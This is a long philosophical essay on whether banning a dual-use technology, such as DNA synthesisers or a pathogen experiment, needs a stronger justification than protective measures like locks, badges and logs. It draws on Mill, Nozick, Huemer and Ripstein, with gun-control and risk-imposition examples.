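# Whether restricting a technology differs ethically from protecting against its misuse

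## What counts as protection and what counts as restriction

A society can respond in two broad ways to a technology that can do serious harm in the wrong hands. It can protect the people, places and things that a wrongdoer might attack or steal, using locks, identity checks and monitoring. It can also restrict the technology itself by deciding what anyone may build, own, release or use. Societies face this choice with pathogens, weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Locking a door seems to burden the public less than banning a machine, which suggests that the ban needs a stronger justification. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as protection and what counts as restriction.

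### One laboratory, six measures

Dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, someone could turn a poxvirus stored in a laboratory, or what the staff learn from it, into a weapon. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Thomas Douglas, 2014) gives three conditions for a dual-use problem: someone is considering a project that will probably create or spread scientific knowledge; people could use the knowledge in morally desirable and undesirable ways; and the risk of undesirable use is high enough that it is unclear whether the project is permissible.

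In 2001 Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox. *Dual-use decision making* (2015) reports that it killed every vaccinated mouse, every mouse without immunity and 60% of the mice with genetic resistance. The work might have helped to control rodent plagues. But poxviruses are genetically similar, so a malicious reader might have tried the same approach on a poxvirus that spreads among people.

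The laboratory's managers or the government could lock the virus in a freezer, put a badge reader on the door, log who does what, require a licence to work there, ban one kind of experiment (such as the one with mousepox), or ban equipment such as DNA synthesisers.

A *protective measure* guards a person, place or asset against misuse while leaving the technology lawful to build and use. This report uses "misuse" as *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (2025) does, to mean any unethical or malicious application, civilian or military. A *restriction* is a limit, backed by law or by a developer's decision, on what technology people may build, release, own or use.

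The two ends of the list are easy to sort. The lock on the freezer is protection, because it keeps out thieves, who had no right to the virus, and lets researchers with a key carry on as before. The equipment ban is a restriction, because it also affects people who have never handled a pathogen and wanted the machine to study wheat. The ban on one kind of experiment is a narrower restriction. The lock also fits a definition of security that Mordini (2014), in *Considering the Human Implications of New and Emerging Technologies*, takes from an advisory group of the International Organization for Standardization. The group defined security as protection against threats to people, physical assets, infrastructure and information. It added that security "enhances freedom and protects individual rights", including privacy, which is plausible for the lock but less obvious for the badge, the log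 and the licence.

The badge reader is a form of *access control*, a check that decides who may enter a place, hold a material or use a system, and for what purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry on *access control* describes a process of "granting or denying specific requests" to use information or enter facilities. If every qualified virologist can get a badge, the badge reader only protects the virus. But if the laboratory is the only one in the country with the right equipment, and it admits only government staff, the badge reader determines who may use the technology at all.

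A log does not stop anyone, but NIST's entry for an *access control mechanism* includes operating and management procedures that detect unauthorised access, so a security plan can include a log alongside a badge reader. The log also records what honest staff do, however, and a researcher who expects an inspector to read it may drop a lawful experiment because the entry would look odd.

Licensing is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* explains that a licence frees its holder from a duty not to do the licensed thing, so someone with a driving licence has no duty not to drive. A licence would be pointless unless other people did have that duty. A licensing scheme is therefore a general ban with exceptions, which makes it a restriction in form even if its only purpose is to keep the technology away from criminals.

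People who work on crime prevention don't separate protection from restriction. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a chart that UNODC, the United Nations crime office, credits to Cornish and Clarke (2003), lists electronic card access, "smart" guns and limits on selling spray paint to juveniles in the same column, "Increase the Effort". The Police Foundation's *modes of prevention* likewise groups limits on access to targets, tools, information and skills into a single mode. These schemes sort measures by how they hinder an offender. That is a sensible way to plan against burglary, but it doesn't show whether the measures burden everyone else differently, so it is weak evidence against a moral difference.

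Biosecurity policy has moved along the list of six. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), earlier dual-use policy tried to stop the spread of technologies and materials through export controls and legal duties on researchers who handled select agents (pathogens and toxins on an official US list). An influential US report of 2004 treated research itself as the concern. The earlier policy already mixed protection with restriction, and the later concern with research raises the option of banning one kind of experiment.

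### Four questions that the contrast runs together

Much of the difficulty in sorting the badge, the log and the licence comes from asking several questions at once: whose conduct the measure limits, whether innocent people lose options, whether the measure commands or physically blocks, and who controls it. Cuéllar (2002) separated such questions in *Legal and Ethical Constraints on Terrorism Prevention Technologies*, arguing that the ethical limits on a preventive technology should depend on how invasive it is, whom it targets, what goal it serves and how feasible it is to restrain its abuse. He was writing about the state's own sensors and databases, so applying his approach to a ban on laboratory equipment extends it.

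A measure often limits the conduct of people who are not themselves dangerous. While a lock on the freezer obstructs the thief, a ban on the mousepox experiment obstructs virologists in the hope of stopping someone else who would copy their method, perhaps years later. The virologists may intend no harm, which makes dual-use cases awkward for any theory that ties limits on a person to what that person does.

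Whether a measure counts as protection or restriction doesn't settle how much it burdens innocent people. A slow badge system can burden honest staff more than a ban on an experiment that nobody wanted to run. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* (2017) warns that it will be difficult to manage the dual-use problem without inappropriately limiting science, and that the gains in security are uncertain. The burden also depends on how precisely a measure targets danger. Cuéllar cited McCarthyism and the internment of Japanese Americans, in which the authorities used crude categories as a stand-in for danger. He suggested that far fewer people might have suffered if an accurate screening technology had been used, though he admitted that such accuracy was a heroic assumption. By this reasoning, a precise restriction could burden fewer innocent people than an imprecise protective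 measure.

A command also works differently from a barrier. A virologist who faces a ban can still run the experiment and be punished afterwards, but a locked door keeps her out whether or not any rule forbids her to enter. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a spy who has clearance to enter a secret building but is sitting in a foreign prison, and so has permission without ability. The virologist who faces a ban is in the reverse position. The equipment ban is a command to manufacturers and sellers and, if they obey, a barrier to would-be buyers. The legal scholar Michael Rich uses the term "impossibility structure" for cases where a government mandate makes a crime practically impossible.

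The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that even physical force need not restrict a person's freedom. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought that anyone might seize him "without any real infringement of his liberty", because he does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought others should warn the man and let him choose. The example concerns a person's own safety, so it applies imperfectly to pathogens, but it suggests that the wrong in blocking someone depends heavily on what that person wants and knows.

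Finally, control can lie with many people. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018) lists several groups that decide about risky research, including scientists, who choose what to study; universities, which regulate their members; professional societies, which influence codes of conduct; and publishers, who decide whether results appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* retells an example from Philip Pettit in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on a day's notice, however much she pleads. The lock obstructs her, but Bob answers to her for how he uses the keys. He would not if he had taken them on his own initiative, even though the lock would obstruct her in the same way.

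Applied to the laboratory, the four questions give roughly these answers.

| Measure | Whose conduct it limits | What innocent people lose | Command or barrier | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked freezer | Anyone without a key | Almost nothing | Barrier | The laboratory |
| Badge reader | Anyone without a badge | Entry, if the laboratory refuses them | Barrier | The laboratory |
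| Log | Staff, indirectly | Some privacy | Neither, unless staff must fill it in | The laboratory or an inspector |
| Licence | Everyone without one | Time and fees, or the work itself | Command | A public authority |
| Ban on one experiment | Researchers | One line of inquiry | Command | A legislature, funder or university |
| Ban on equipment | Makers, sellers and owners | Every harmless use | Command to sellers, barrier to buyers | A legislature |

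The answers do not all change at the same row. Innocent people can lose something substantial from the badge reader onwards, commands become central to the measure at the licence, and control can pass to people outside the laboratory as early as the log. "Protection" and "restriction" are therefore useful names for the two ends of the list, and "access control" for the badge reader and the licence, but a measure's effect on anyone's rights can't be determined from these names.

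### The moral vocabulary

Freedom as *non-interference* is the idea that a person is free to the extent that other people leave her alone. A virologist is free in this sense to run an experiment if nobody stops her. Isaiah Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, called this "negative" liberty and contrasted it with "positive" liberty, which is being one's own master. His distinction differs from the one between protection and restriction, since a lock and a ban can both reduce negative liberty. Berlin counted only obstacles for which other people are responsible, so someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air has lost no political freedom. He also observed that negative liberty depends on how far control extends, not on who exercises it, so a liberal-minded despot might allow more of it than a democracy.

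Political theorists in the republican tradition (unrelated to the US party) reject this neglect of who holds power. They define freedom as *non-domination*, the absence of anyone with unchecked power to interfere. A laboratory director who can cancel any badge on a whim dominates her staff even if she never cancels one. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain of the other's choices. Hamilton also cites Pettit's image for freedom, which fits the badge reader well. Open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can close them with little difficulty or penalty.

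Critics reply that non-domination is just another name for *secure* non-interference. Pettit answers that a slave with a reliably kind master may be secure but still has a master. The republican view also has a gap. A community could regulate life in minute detail by fair and public rules, leaving its members little freedom of choice although nobody dominated them. Both ideas seem necessary for the laboratory, non-interference to measure how much the staff can do and non-domination to identify who can take it away. Republicans also disagree about what makes power unchecked. On a procedural account, the director's power over badges is acceptable if effective, publicly known rules reliably control it, while on a democratic account the people who need the badges must share in that control.

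A *claim-right* places a duty on others. People who live near a laboratory, for example, have a claim-right that its staff not infect them. A *liberty*, which the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called a privilege, is only the absence of a duty, so a virologist is at liberty to use a machine if she has no duty not to use it. A liberty alone gives her little protection, just as a walker who is at liberty to pick up a shell on the beach isn't wronged if someone else takes it first. If she has only a liberty, a ban on the machine removes it without breaching any duty owed to her. If she also has a claim that others not interfere with her research, the ban goes against her right. It therefore matters which liberties deserve to be backed by such a claim. One guide is the *liberty interest* at stake, which is a person's interest in being free to do something, weighed by how much it matters to running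 her own life. Choosing a field of research, for example, plausibly matters more than choosing a brand of centrifuge.

Hohfeld's scheme also provides the clearest sense in which a ban and a lock differ in kind. A legislature that bans an experiment changes researchers' duties, whereas a lock changes only what they are able to do. This distinction does not separate restriction from protection, because a licence requirement creates duties even when it exists to keep thieves out, and a company that declines to sell a dangerous machine creates none, though it limits what people can use. A right to security does not separate them either. Mordini notes that it could be a liberty, which requires the state only to leave people alone to pursue their safety, or a claim-right, which requires the state to protect them actively. The second reading could support both the freezer lock and the equipment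 ban, and Mordini worried that it would extend "security" to most human activities.

Someone who goes against a right *infringes* it, and if they have no justification, they also *violate* it. In the standard example, from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, a starving man who eats a pie from a neighbour's window sill may infringe the neighbour's property right without violating it, and he still owes an apology and, if he can manage it, compensation. Philosophers called specificationists hold that a fully stated property right never covered such a case, so the man infringed nothing. If a justified ban on an experiment infringes a researcher's right, the state may owe her something for the work she lost, but that debt is hard to explain on the specificationist view.

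The *harm principle*, which Mill (1859) set out in *On Liberty*, holds that society may compel a person only "to prevent harm to others", and never merely for his own good. The state may stop a virologist from releasing the virus, but may not stop her from working late merely to protect her own health. The principle does not settle the choice between the freezer and the ban, since both aim to prevent harm to others. It is harder to apply when someone's conduct only makes it easier for a stranger to do harm, a problem Mill took up in discussing the sale of poisons. He thought people should generally answer for the evil they do, but for evil they fail to prevent only in clear and grave cases. A virologist whose published method helps a terrorist does not fit neatly into either category.

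### Three positions

Few authors address the contrast between protection and restriction directly. Mill, Berlin and Pettit wrote about liberty in general, and the dual-use literature mostly concerns what scientists should study and publish. But their arguments, together with some from criminal law theory, support three positions on it. The first is that restricting a technology needs a stronger justification than protecting against its misuse, because a restriction takes options from people who would have harmed nobody. The second is that a rule can be more respectful of people than a barrier, since a person who faces a rule still decides whether to obey it. The third is that a single standard should apply to barriers and bans alike, such as the proportionality test, in which courts weigh a measure's aim and effectiveness against how much it limits rights.

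## The case that restricting technology needs the stronger justification

A laboratory doesn't owe anyone an explanation for locking its freezer, but most people would expect a government to explain a ban on DNA synthesisers. The argument for that expectation has five steps.

1. The owner of a place or thing already has a right to exclude others from it. A lock enforces that right, and a thief whom it stops loses nothing he was entitled to.
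2. A legal ban on a technology applies to everyone, including people who would have used it without wronging anybody.
3. Taking an option from someone who has wronged nobody, and is not about to, needs a special justification. It is not enough that other people would benefit.
4. Locking one's own door needs no such justification.
5. A ban on a technology therefore needs a stronger justification than a lock.

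The conclusion is only comparative, so many bans might still be justified. It also doesn't cover every restriction. A company that declines to sell a dangerous machine is exercising a right over its own property, so by the first step its decision resembles the lock more than the ban. Guardrails, the limits that a company builds into the products it sells, are a harder case, which the philosopher Kevin Mills has discussed. The fourth step also doesn't apply to every protective measure. A state that orders private laboratories to log their staff's work for inspectors isn't enforcing a right to exclude that it already had.

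Most of the disagreement is about the third step, and in particular about what would count as a special justification.

### Poisons and innocent buyers

In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill used the sale of poisons to examine how far the state may limit liberty to prevent crime rather than punish it afterwards. He accepted that governments should take precautions against crime, and that anyone may stop a person who is evidently preparing one. But he thought officials were far more likely to abuse the power to prevent crime than the power to punish it, because almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier. For example, a government could correctly say that driving lessons help bank robbers escape, and use that as a reason to restrict them.

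Mill then said that the state would be right to ban the manufacture and sale of poisons if people bought and used them only to commit murder. But people also want poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and the state cannot obstruct the murderer's purchase without obstructing everyone else's. Mill objected to such obstruction because it infringes the liberty of the buyer, not that of the maker or seller.

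Mill looked for ways to regulate poison sales that would hinder murderers and hardly affect other customers. He approved of compulsory warning labels, since no buyer could wish not to know that a substance is poisonous. He rejected requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because that would make the poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity, and the purpose the buyer gave. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. Jeremy Bentham had called this kind of record "preappointed evidence", like the signatures and witnesses that make a contract hard to forge. The register would take an honest buyer a few minutes and make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

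Other passages in the chapter follow the same pattern. Mill opposed limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, since the limit would inconvenience everyone "because there are some by whom the facility would be abused". He thought a tax meant to make alcohol harder to obtain differed only in degree from prohibition, since it is a prohibition for people who cannot afford the higher price. However, he was willing to let the state allow only people of known good conduct to sell alcohol, and to place a special legal restriction on a man who had been convicted of violence while drunk. That man's own conduct gives the state a reason to restrict him that it lacks for ordinary drinkers.

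Extended to DNA synthesisers, this reasoning implies that a ban would be wrong as long as wheat researchers want them, and that a register of buyers would be acceptable. But a register works mostly through the fear of being caught. It is reasonable to rely on that fear when the crime is a single murder and the murderer hopes to get away with it, but much less so when one misuse could start an epidemic or the buyer doesn't expect to survive, because the evidence would then arrive too late to help anyone. Mill's argument that useful purposes rule out a ban assumes that a milder measure can deal with most of the danger. If none can, his premises do not settle whether the wheat researchers or the potential victims should bear the loss.

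Gun control raises the same problem more sharply. The law already punishes anyone who shoots an innocent person. A gun ban also punishes owners whose only offence is keeping something that someone might misuse. If punishment is a response to wrongdoing, it is hard to see what wrong these owners have done. One reply is that a ban punishes only people who break it, so an owner who hands in her gun loses an option but isn't punished. But this assumes that the state could rightly forbid her to own the gun, which is the point in dispute.

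Some preventive law restricts only the person causing the trouble. Arthur Ripstein's *Prohibition and Preemption* (1999) describes a man whose car alarm goes off when a large insect lands on the hood. A neighbour could sue for tiny damages each time the alarm wakes him, but he can also get an injunction against the owner, so that the state acts before the next disturbance. A ban on car alarms would also bind every other owner of one, and they could fairly object that they had done nothing wrong.

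### Paying people for what a ban costs them

One possible special justification is compensation. It might be permissible for the public to take an option from innocent people as long as it makes up for what they lose. Robert Nozick developed the best-known version of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick, a libertarian, thought of each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. Risk was an awkward subject for him because a driver who sets out for work might cross someone's boundary but has not yet done so.

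Nozick begins his chapter with acts that certainly cross a boundary, and asks why anyone should prohibit them rather than require the wrongdoer to compensate the victim. One of his answers is that if the law allowed people to break arms for a fee, everybody would fear having an arm broken, but only the few whose arms were broken would be paid. He adds that paying a victim just enough to leave her no worse off would give the whole benefit of the transaction to the person who crossed the boundary, whereas in a voluntary sale she could have bargained for a share.

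He then asks why we should not prohibit every crossing that lacks prior consent. Many crossings are accidents, and nobody can identify in advance everyone they might injure by accident, let alone negotiate with them. People who faced punishment for every accident would be afraid to do much at all.

Risky acts make both problems worse. Nozick considers a threshold for expected harm, on which an act violates someone's rights if

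*probability of harm × size of harm > some fixed amount*.

Ignoring risks below some minimum seems reasonable for a one-in-a-billion chance of a broken leg. But it fits badly with the rest of a theory of rights, because stealing a pin violates the owner's rights even though the harm is minute. If certain harms don't have to reach a minimum size to violate rights, it is unclear why possible harms should. Forbidding all risky acts would be absurd, since a great many ordinary acts slightly raise someone's risk, and a society that banned them could hardly claim to presume in favour of liberty. Permitting them all and requiring payment after an injury would expose people to dangers they reasonably fear, and some of those who cause injuries, such as drivers, could never pay.

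Nozick's compromise is the *principle of compensation*. People may forbid someone to do a risky act to make themselves safer, but they must then compensate that person for the disadvantage. His example is a man with epilepsy whom the public forbids to drive, although he might never have hurt anyone. The public should cover what he needs to live a normal life without a car, which might mean paying his taxi fares. It does not owe him the full value he placed on driving, because the principle covers only his disadvantage compared with other people's normal situation.

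It would be strange if someone who wanted to play Russian roulette on strangers could demand compensation for being stopped. Nozick therefore suggests limiting the principle to activities that almost everyone does and that matter in their lives, such as driving. Along with the roulette, he excludes an unusually dangerous manufacturing process. This makes the principle a weak defence of new or specialised technology. A ban on cars or telephones would require a lot of compensation, but a ban on DNA synthesisers might require none, since few people use them. That seems unfair to the wheat researcher, whose career suffers no less because her work is rare. The roulette player is surely disqualified because his game is very dangerous and has almost no value, and neither is true of her work.

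Nozick needed the principle to show how a dominant protection agency could stop independent people from enforcing justice by unreliable methods, and so become a state, without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that this attempt fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, the public may still owe something to the people whose restriction made it safer, but that claim would need separate support. One source of support is that a justified infringement of a right can still leave a debt, as in the case of the stolen pie.

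A modest form of the argument for a stronger justification holds up. Even when a ban is fully justified, the government owes compensation to the innocent people it restricts, which it would not owe if it only protected against misuse. A government that cannot or will not compensate them therefore has one more reason to choose protection over a ban.

### How much good a ban must do

If a ban infringes a right of innocent people, its benefits must be large enough to justify the infringement. In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, Huemer (2003) claims that people have a *prima facie* right to own firearms, meaning a right that carries weight but that strong enough reasons can override. He argues that a ban on all private guns, the only restriction he considers, would have to prevent many times as many deaths as it caused.

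Huemer starts from a presumption in favour of liberty and looks for reasons to deny a right to own a gun. Owning a gun harms nobody by itself. It makes a wrong easier to commit, but someone must still decide to commit it, and the law does not normally prohibit an activity only because it makes wrongdoing easier. A critic could reply that the state cannot tell in advance which owners will turn violent, so it must disarm everyone. Huemer answers that this is a reason for overriding the right and does not show that there is no right. If giving his car to someone else would increase total welfare, it would not follow that he had no claim to the car.

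The right to own a gun matters partly because shooting is important in many owners' lives, but mostly because guns can be used for self-defence. Huemer imagines a killer who breaks into a house while an accomplice holds the victim down. Holding someone for a few moments is usually a minor wrong, but here it is close to murder, because it stops the victim from defending himself. If the accomplice instead takes the gun that the victim keeps by the bed, this seems about as bad. Huemer argues that a gun ban does the same thing to owners who would have used their guns to survive an attack.

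The state would not know who these owners are, but Huemer thinks this makes no difference. Someone who ties up a family of five where he knows wolves will eat one or two of them is no less guilty because he doesn't know which ones will die. Finally, Huemer appeals to the common view that a judge may not convict an innocent defendant, who would then be executed, to prevent a riot that would kill several people. If killing one innocent person to save several is wrong, and if disarming a person who then dies is comparable to killing her, then a ban that prevents somewhat more deaths than it causes is also wrong.

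The argument requires that some people would die because of a gun ban. Huemer cites fifteen surveys since 1976 that put defensive gun uses in the United States at between 760,000 and 3.6 million a year. A 1993 survey that he counts among the more reliable estimated 2.5 million, including 400,000 in which the respondent thought the gun had certainly or almost certainly saved a life. He concedes that respondents almost certainly overestimated the danger. He also points to lower crime in American jurisdictions with more guns, without claiming to have proved that gun laws cause crime. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog objects that such comparisons show at most what happens when cooperative people give up their guns and determined criminals keep theirs. This objection matters more to whether a ban would save lives overall than to the claim about rights, which requires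 only that some people would predictably die because they had no gun.

The philosophers Nicholas Dixon and Jeff McMahan attacked the claim about rights. McMahan argued that self-defence is only one means of being secure against attack, so a ban that makes a person much less likely to be attacked respects the more basic right to security. Huemer (2019) defends his position against both in *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*. His central example is a woman who tries to buy a gun because her estranged husband is violent and much stronger than she is. Her right is the one at issue, and a ban makes her less safe even though it may make society safer.

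Crummett and Swenson, in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* (2019), accept that this answers Dixon and McMahan but think that Huemer's argument probably fails anyway. They borrow a case from Caspar Hare in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pushing a sixth off a footbridge would stop it. All six are locked in suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing would therefore lower each person's chance of dying from five in six to one in six. Someone who cared about each of the six individually would push, and anyone who thinks pushing is wrong must explain why we should act against what is, as far as anyone can tell, in the interest of every person involved.

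Hare also builds up to the case in stages. In the first, one person is in one of six suitcases, five on the track and one on the bridge, and you don't know which. Pushing the suitcase on the bridge gives that person a five-in-six chance of being saved, so you should push. In the second, there are six separate tracks with one person at each. Five of these people are on the rails and one is on a bridge, but you don't know which one. You should push at each track, whatever you do at the others. If you should push at each track, you should push at all six, which kills one person and saves five. One might object that so many pushes make it too likely that you will kill someone, but by the same reasoning surgeons should retire early because the chance that they will kill a patient grows with each operation.

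Crummett and Swenson apply this to the state. If a ban raises each person's chance of staying safe, given what the government knows, the right to security is no objection to it, even though some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Huemer's standard would rule out a ban that prevented 300 deaths and caused 200, but theirs would not. They do not claim that any actual ban would do this, and they set aside objections based on the owners' autonomy or recreation. They also say that the law should accommodate people in special circumstances wherever feasible. These people would presumably include the woman with the violent husband, if she can show that she is in danger.

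I find that last qualification more important for technology in general than it is for guns, because the people who would gain from a technology are often easy to identify. -

A ban on one line of virus research lowers the expected safety of patients whose disease the research might have cured, and a government can often tell which disease that is. These patients differ from the people in Hare's case, who all face the same odds. Huemer's demand for a much larger benefit therefore still has some force for them, but only if the research was likely to help them.

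### Whether imposing a risk wrongs people

According to the second step of the argument, the people a ban affects have wronged nobody. This may be false if imposing a serious risk is itself a wrong. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus would then be more like the neighbour with the car alarm than like a wheat researcher.

Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, describes a case in which Shooter creeps into her sleeping housemate's room, points a revolver at her and plays one round of Russian roulette. The gun doesn't fire, and Shooter never does it again. Almost everyone thinks that Shooter did something seriously wrong. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, explains why by arguing that exposure to risk is itself a harm. As Bowen presents Finkelstein's view, people want not to be at risk, and frustrating that desire makes their lives worse even if the danger passes.

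Critics argue that this view fails whether it counts people's actual desires or only their fully informed ones. If actual desires count, someone who doesn't mind a risk isn't harmed by it, and people often want things that are bad for them. If only fully informed desires count, the risk disappears, since a fully informed person would know whether the gun was going to fire. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can answer both objections. A theory that ties wellbeing to desire should accept that an indifferent person isn't harmed, and a person can be fully informed before a decision, knowing everything relevant, including the odds, without knowing the outcome.

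He nevertheless denies that risk is a harm, or allows it only in a small range of cases. He uses the standard test, on which an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The sleeping housemate might be distressed when she finds out, or buy a lock for her door, but these are later effects of the risk and might never happen.

Whether this rescues the argument for a stronger justification depends on how one reads the harm principle. Bowen contrasts two readings. On Joel Feinberg's, preventing harm to others counts in favour of a criminal law, so a ban on harmless ownership has some support whenever it prevents shootings. On the stricter reading, which Bowen attributes to Mill, the state may restrict conduct only if that conduct would itself have harmed others. The ban then has no support unless risk is a harm, so denying that risk is a harm protects the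 owner. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, similarly argues that imposing a risk in the frequentist sense (the rate at which some kind of exposure leads to injury) should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm.

But people can wrong others without harming them. In Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, who never notices her. On several plausible accounts she wrongs him, whether or not she harms him. Bowen agrees that risk matters morally even though it is rarely a harm. So defenders of the argument can't rely on the absence of harm. They need to show that owning a dangerous technology is unlike playing roulette or driving drunk.

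The most promising difference in Huemer's account is the separate decision to do wrong. Shooter and Beth create the danger themselves, whereas the owner of a DNA synthesiser creates a danger only if she, or someone who steals or copies from her, later decides to do wrong. Statistics about a group also do not show that a given member is dangerous. Dixon had argued that everyone could lose control and kill, because everyone can have a heated argument and 34.5% of murders in 1990 arose from arguments. Huemer replied that if 34.5% of people who run a four-minute mile have black hair, it doesn't follow that a man with black hair can run one. He added that over 89% of adult murderers in the 75 largest American counties in 1988 already had adult criminal records.

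This answer works well for tools that are safe until somebody misuses them, but it fails for technology that endangers others even when honest people use it carefully, such as an experiment with a pathogen that might escape. It also weakens as the possible harm grows. Huemer put accidental gun deaths at about 0.3 per 100,000 Americans a year, which is roughly one death for every 90,000 owners. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory has a one-in-a-million chance each year of releasing a virus that would kill a million people. Its expected toll is one death a year, about 90,000 times that of the average gun owner. Even someone who accepts everything Huemer says about guns could think that the laboratory imposes an excessive risk and has no right to do the work that a ban would stop.

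The roulette case also suggests a doubt about the fourth step. If the housemate buys a lock, she pays to protect herself from a danger that Shooter created. A society that relies on protection may similarly leave potential victims to pay for their own protection while the owners of dangerous technology keep the benefits. That society might need to justify leaving people to protect themselves, even though they need no justification for doing so.

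### Tools that nobody has invented yet

Most of these arguments concern things people already own. Montana's 2025 right-to-compute law likewise covers owning and using computing resources. A right to use an existing tool may not support a right to invent a new one.

The presumption in favour of liberty applies to inventing a technology as well as to owning one. Someone who designs a machine in her garage has harmed nobody, and a government that stops her should have a reason. The argument from self-defence might also extend to invention. If people have a right to effective means of protecting themselves, it would be odd if the right covered only the means available today. A ban on developing a vaccine could leave people as defenceless as a ban on owning one.

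However, Huemer gives gun ownership weight largely because of the lives that owners already lead. A ban would disrupt hobbies and plans built around shooting and take away weapons that people rely on for protection at home. Nobody has built a life around a technology that does not yet exist, so banning it would not cause this disruption. By the standard test for harm, such a ban can still harm people, since a patient whom the invention would have cured is worse off than she would have been without the ban. But that loss is speculative until somebody knows that the invention would have worked.

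Mill's discussion of poisons gives the inventor even less support. He thought that restrictions on production for trade concerned conduct "which society is competent to restrain", and that the liberty at stake in banning a product belonged to the buyer. An inventor who wants to sell her machine would therefore have to appeal to her future customers' liberty. One who builds it for her own use has a stronger case, because she is also the user. An inventor might also appeal to a liberty interest in inquiry and creative work, which for some people matters more than almost anything they could buy. But that interest supports her freedom to think and experiment more strongly than her freedom to sell the result.

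Regulators can use a century of accident records to estimate how often guns kill by accident, but a new device has no record, so neither its inventor nor a regulator can show how large the risk is. If inventors always had the burden of proof, hardly anyone could invent anything, since most useful tools began without a safety record. But if regulators always had it, the public would sometimes learn of a catastrophic danger only after being harmed. The presumption for liberty seems reasonable when an early mistake would be small and reversible, as with most household machines, and much weaker when the first accident could kill people who never agreed to the risk.

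## The case that a rule can respect people more than a barrier

One argument for preferring rules to barriers appeals to fairness towards potential victims. In the roulette case, a lock puts the burden of prevention on the housemate, while a rule forbidding Shooter to play puts it on Shooter. Another argument appeals to respect for the person who might do wrong. Shooter can understand a rule, argue with it, and obey or break it, whereas a lock stops her whatever she thinks. Both arguments are reasons to doubt that protection is always the milder response to a danger. Neither shows that a society should ban a technology, since a ban is a rule for some people and a barrier for others.

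### The neighbour who shoots at cans

Ripstein's *Prohibition and Preemption*, the source of the car alarm example, also discusses a neighbour who shoots at cans on the fence but has not yet hit anyone. Tort law, which deals with private wrongs, usually lets people act as they like and makes them pay damages if they injure someone. Damages are a tolerable remedy for sleep lost to a noisy alarm but a poor one for a fatal shot, because a dead victim cannot receive them. An *injunction*, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, lets the state act before anyone is shot.

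Ripstein weighs three interests: the shooter's liberty to do as he likes, the security of the woman next door, and her own liberty, because she should not have to organise her life around precautions against him. She could go indoors whenever he carries out the cans, wear body armour outside, or build a brick wall. If she did all this carefully enough, he might never hit her, but he would still have taken over the use of her garden, which someone who only counted injuries would miss.

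If a man's hobby of shooting endangers a woman, body armour would keep her safe and let him go on shooting, but she would give up some of her liberty for his hobby. The armour would be an excellent solution if only his liberty and her security mattered. Similarly, someone who needs a lock only because of what another person does gives up some liberty, even if the lock works perfectly.

An injunction still needs more justification than damages. A shooter who faces only damages can decide for himself whether shooting is worth the risk of having to pay, and if he always hits the cans he owes nothing. An injunction takes this decision away from him. It binds him even on afternoons when he would have hurt nobody, and if he disobeys, the court can fine or jail him even though no one is injured. The court also has to rely on a prediction of harm, whereas a court that awards damages can examine an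 injury that has already happened.

The extra justification is easy to find in the shooter's case, because the possible injury is grave, money can't repair it, and he can shoot at a range instead. The car alarm is a closer case. Each disturbance is trivial, but suing after every one would be so tedious that the neighbour would probably put up with the noise. An order to fix the alarm would be a small burden on its owner by comparison.

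The woman could also climb over the fence and take the gun. Ripstein prefers an injunction to such forcible self-help, even though either could end the shooting. If she takes the gun, she alone decides how dangerous her neighbour is and how much of his liberty to remove, and she has an obvious reason to overestimate the danger. He may resist, and then whoever is stronger will settle what their rights are. A court can hear both of them and order something less drastic, such as a solid backstop behind the cans, which lets the shooter keep his gun and leaves it up to him to comply.

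This preference is compatible with locks and walls in general. A wall on the woman's own land takes nothing that belongs to her neighbour, while seizing his gun does. Ripstein's account counts against an arrangement in which she has to supply the wall, or the force, because the state will not tell her neighbour to stop.

The account also helps explain how a ban could justly punish gun owners who seem to have wronged nobody. Someone who defies an injunction does wrong even if his bullets hit only cans, because the court has set fair terms for him and his neighbour and he has taken more liberty than those terms allow. He is punished for taking that extra liberty, whether or not he would ever shoot anyone. On this view, the state may punish a person for keeping a banned gun if the ban fairly balances the liberty and security of everyone it affects. If the ban is unfair, the punishment is again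 hard to justify, because passing a law is not enough to make a harmless owner guilty of anything serious.

Applying this reasoning to a valuable technology with many users, rather than to one neighbour, goes beyond Ripstein's two cases and may fail in several places. An injunction names one man, gives him a hearing and stops shots he fires himself. A ban on DNA synthesisers would bind thousands of people who endanger nobody unless someone else decides to do wrong. They would also lose more, since a researcher who has to abandon her work on wheat loses much more than a man who has to drive to a shooting range.

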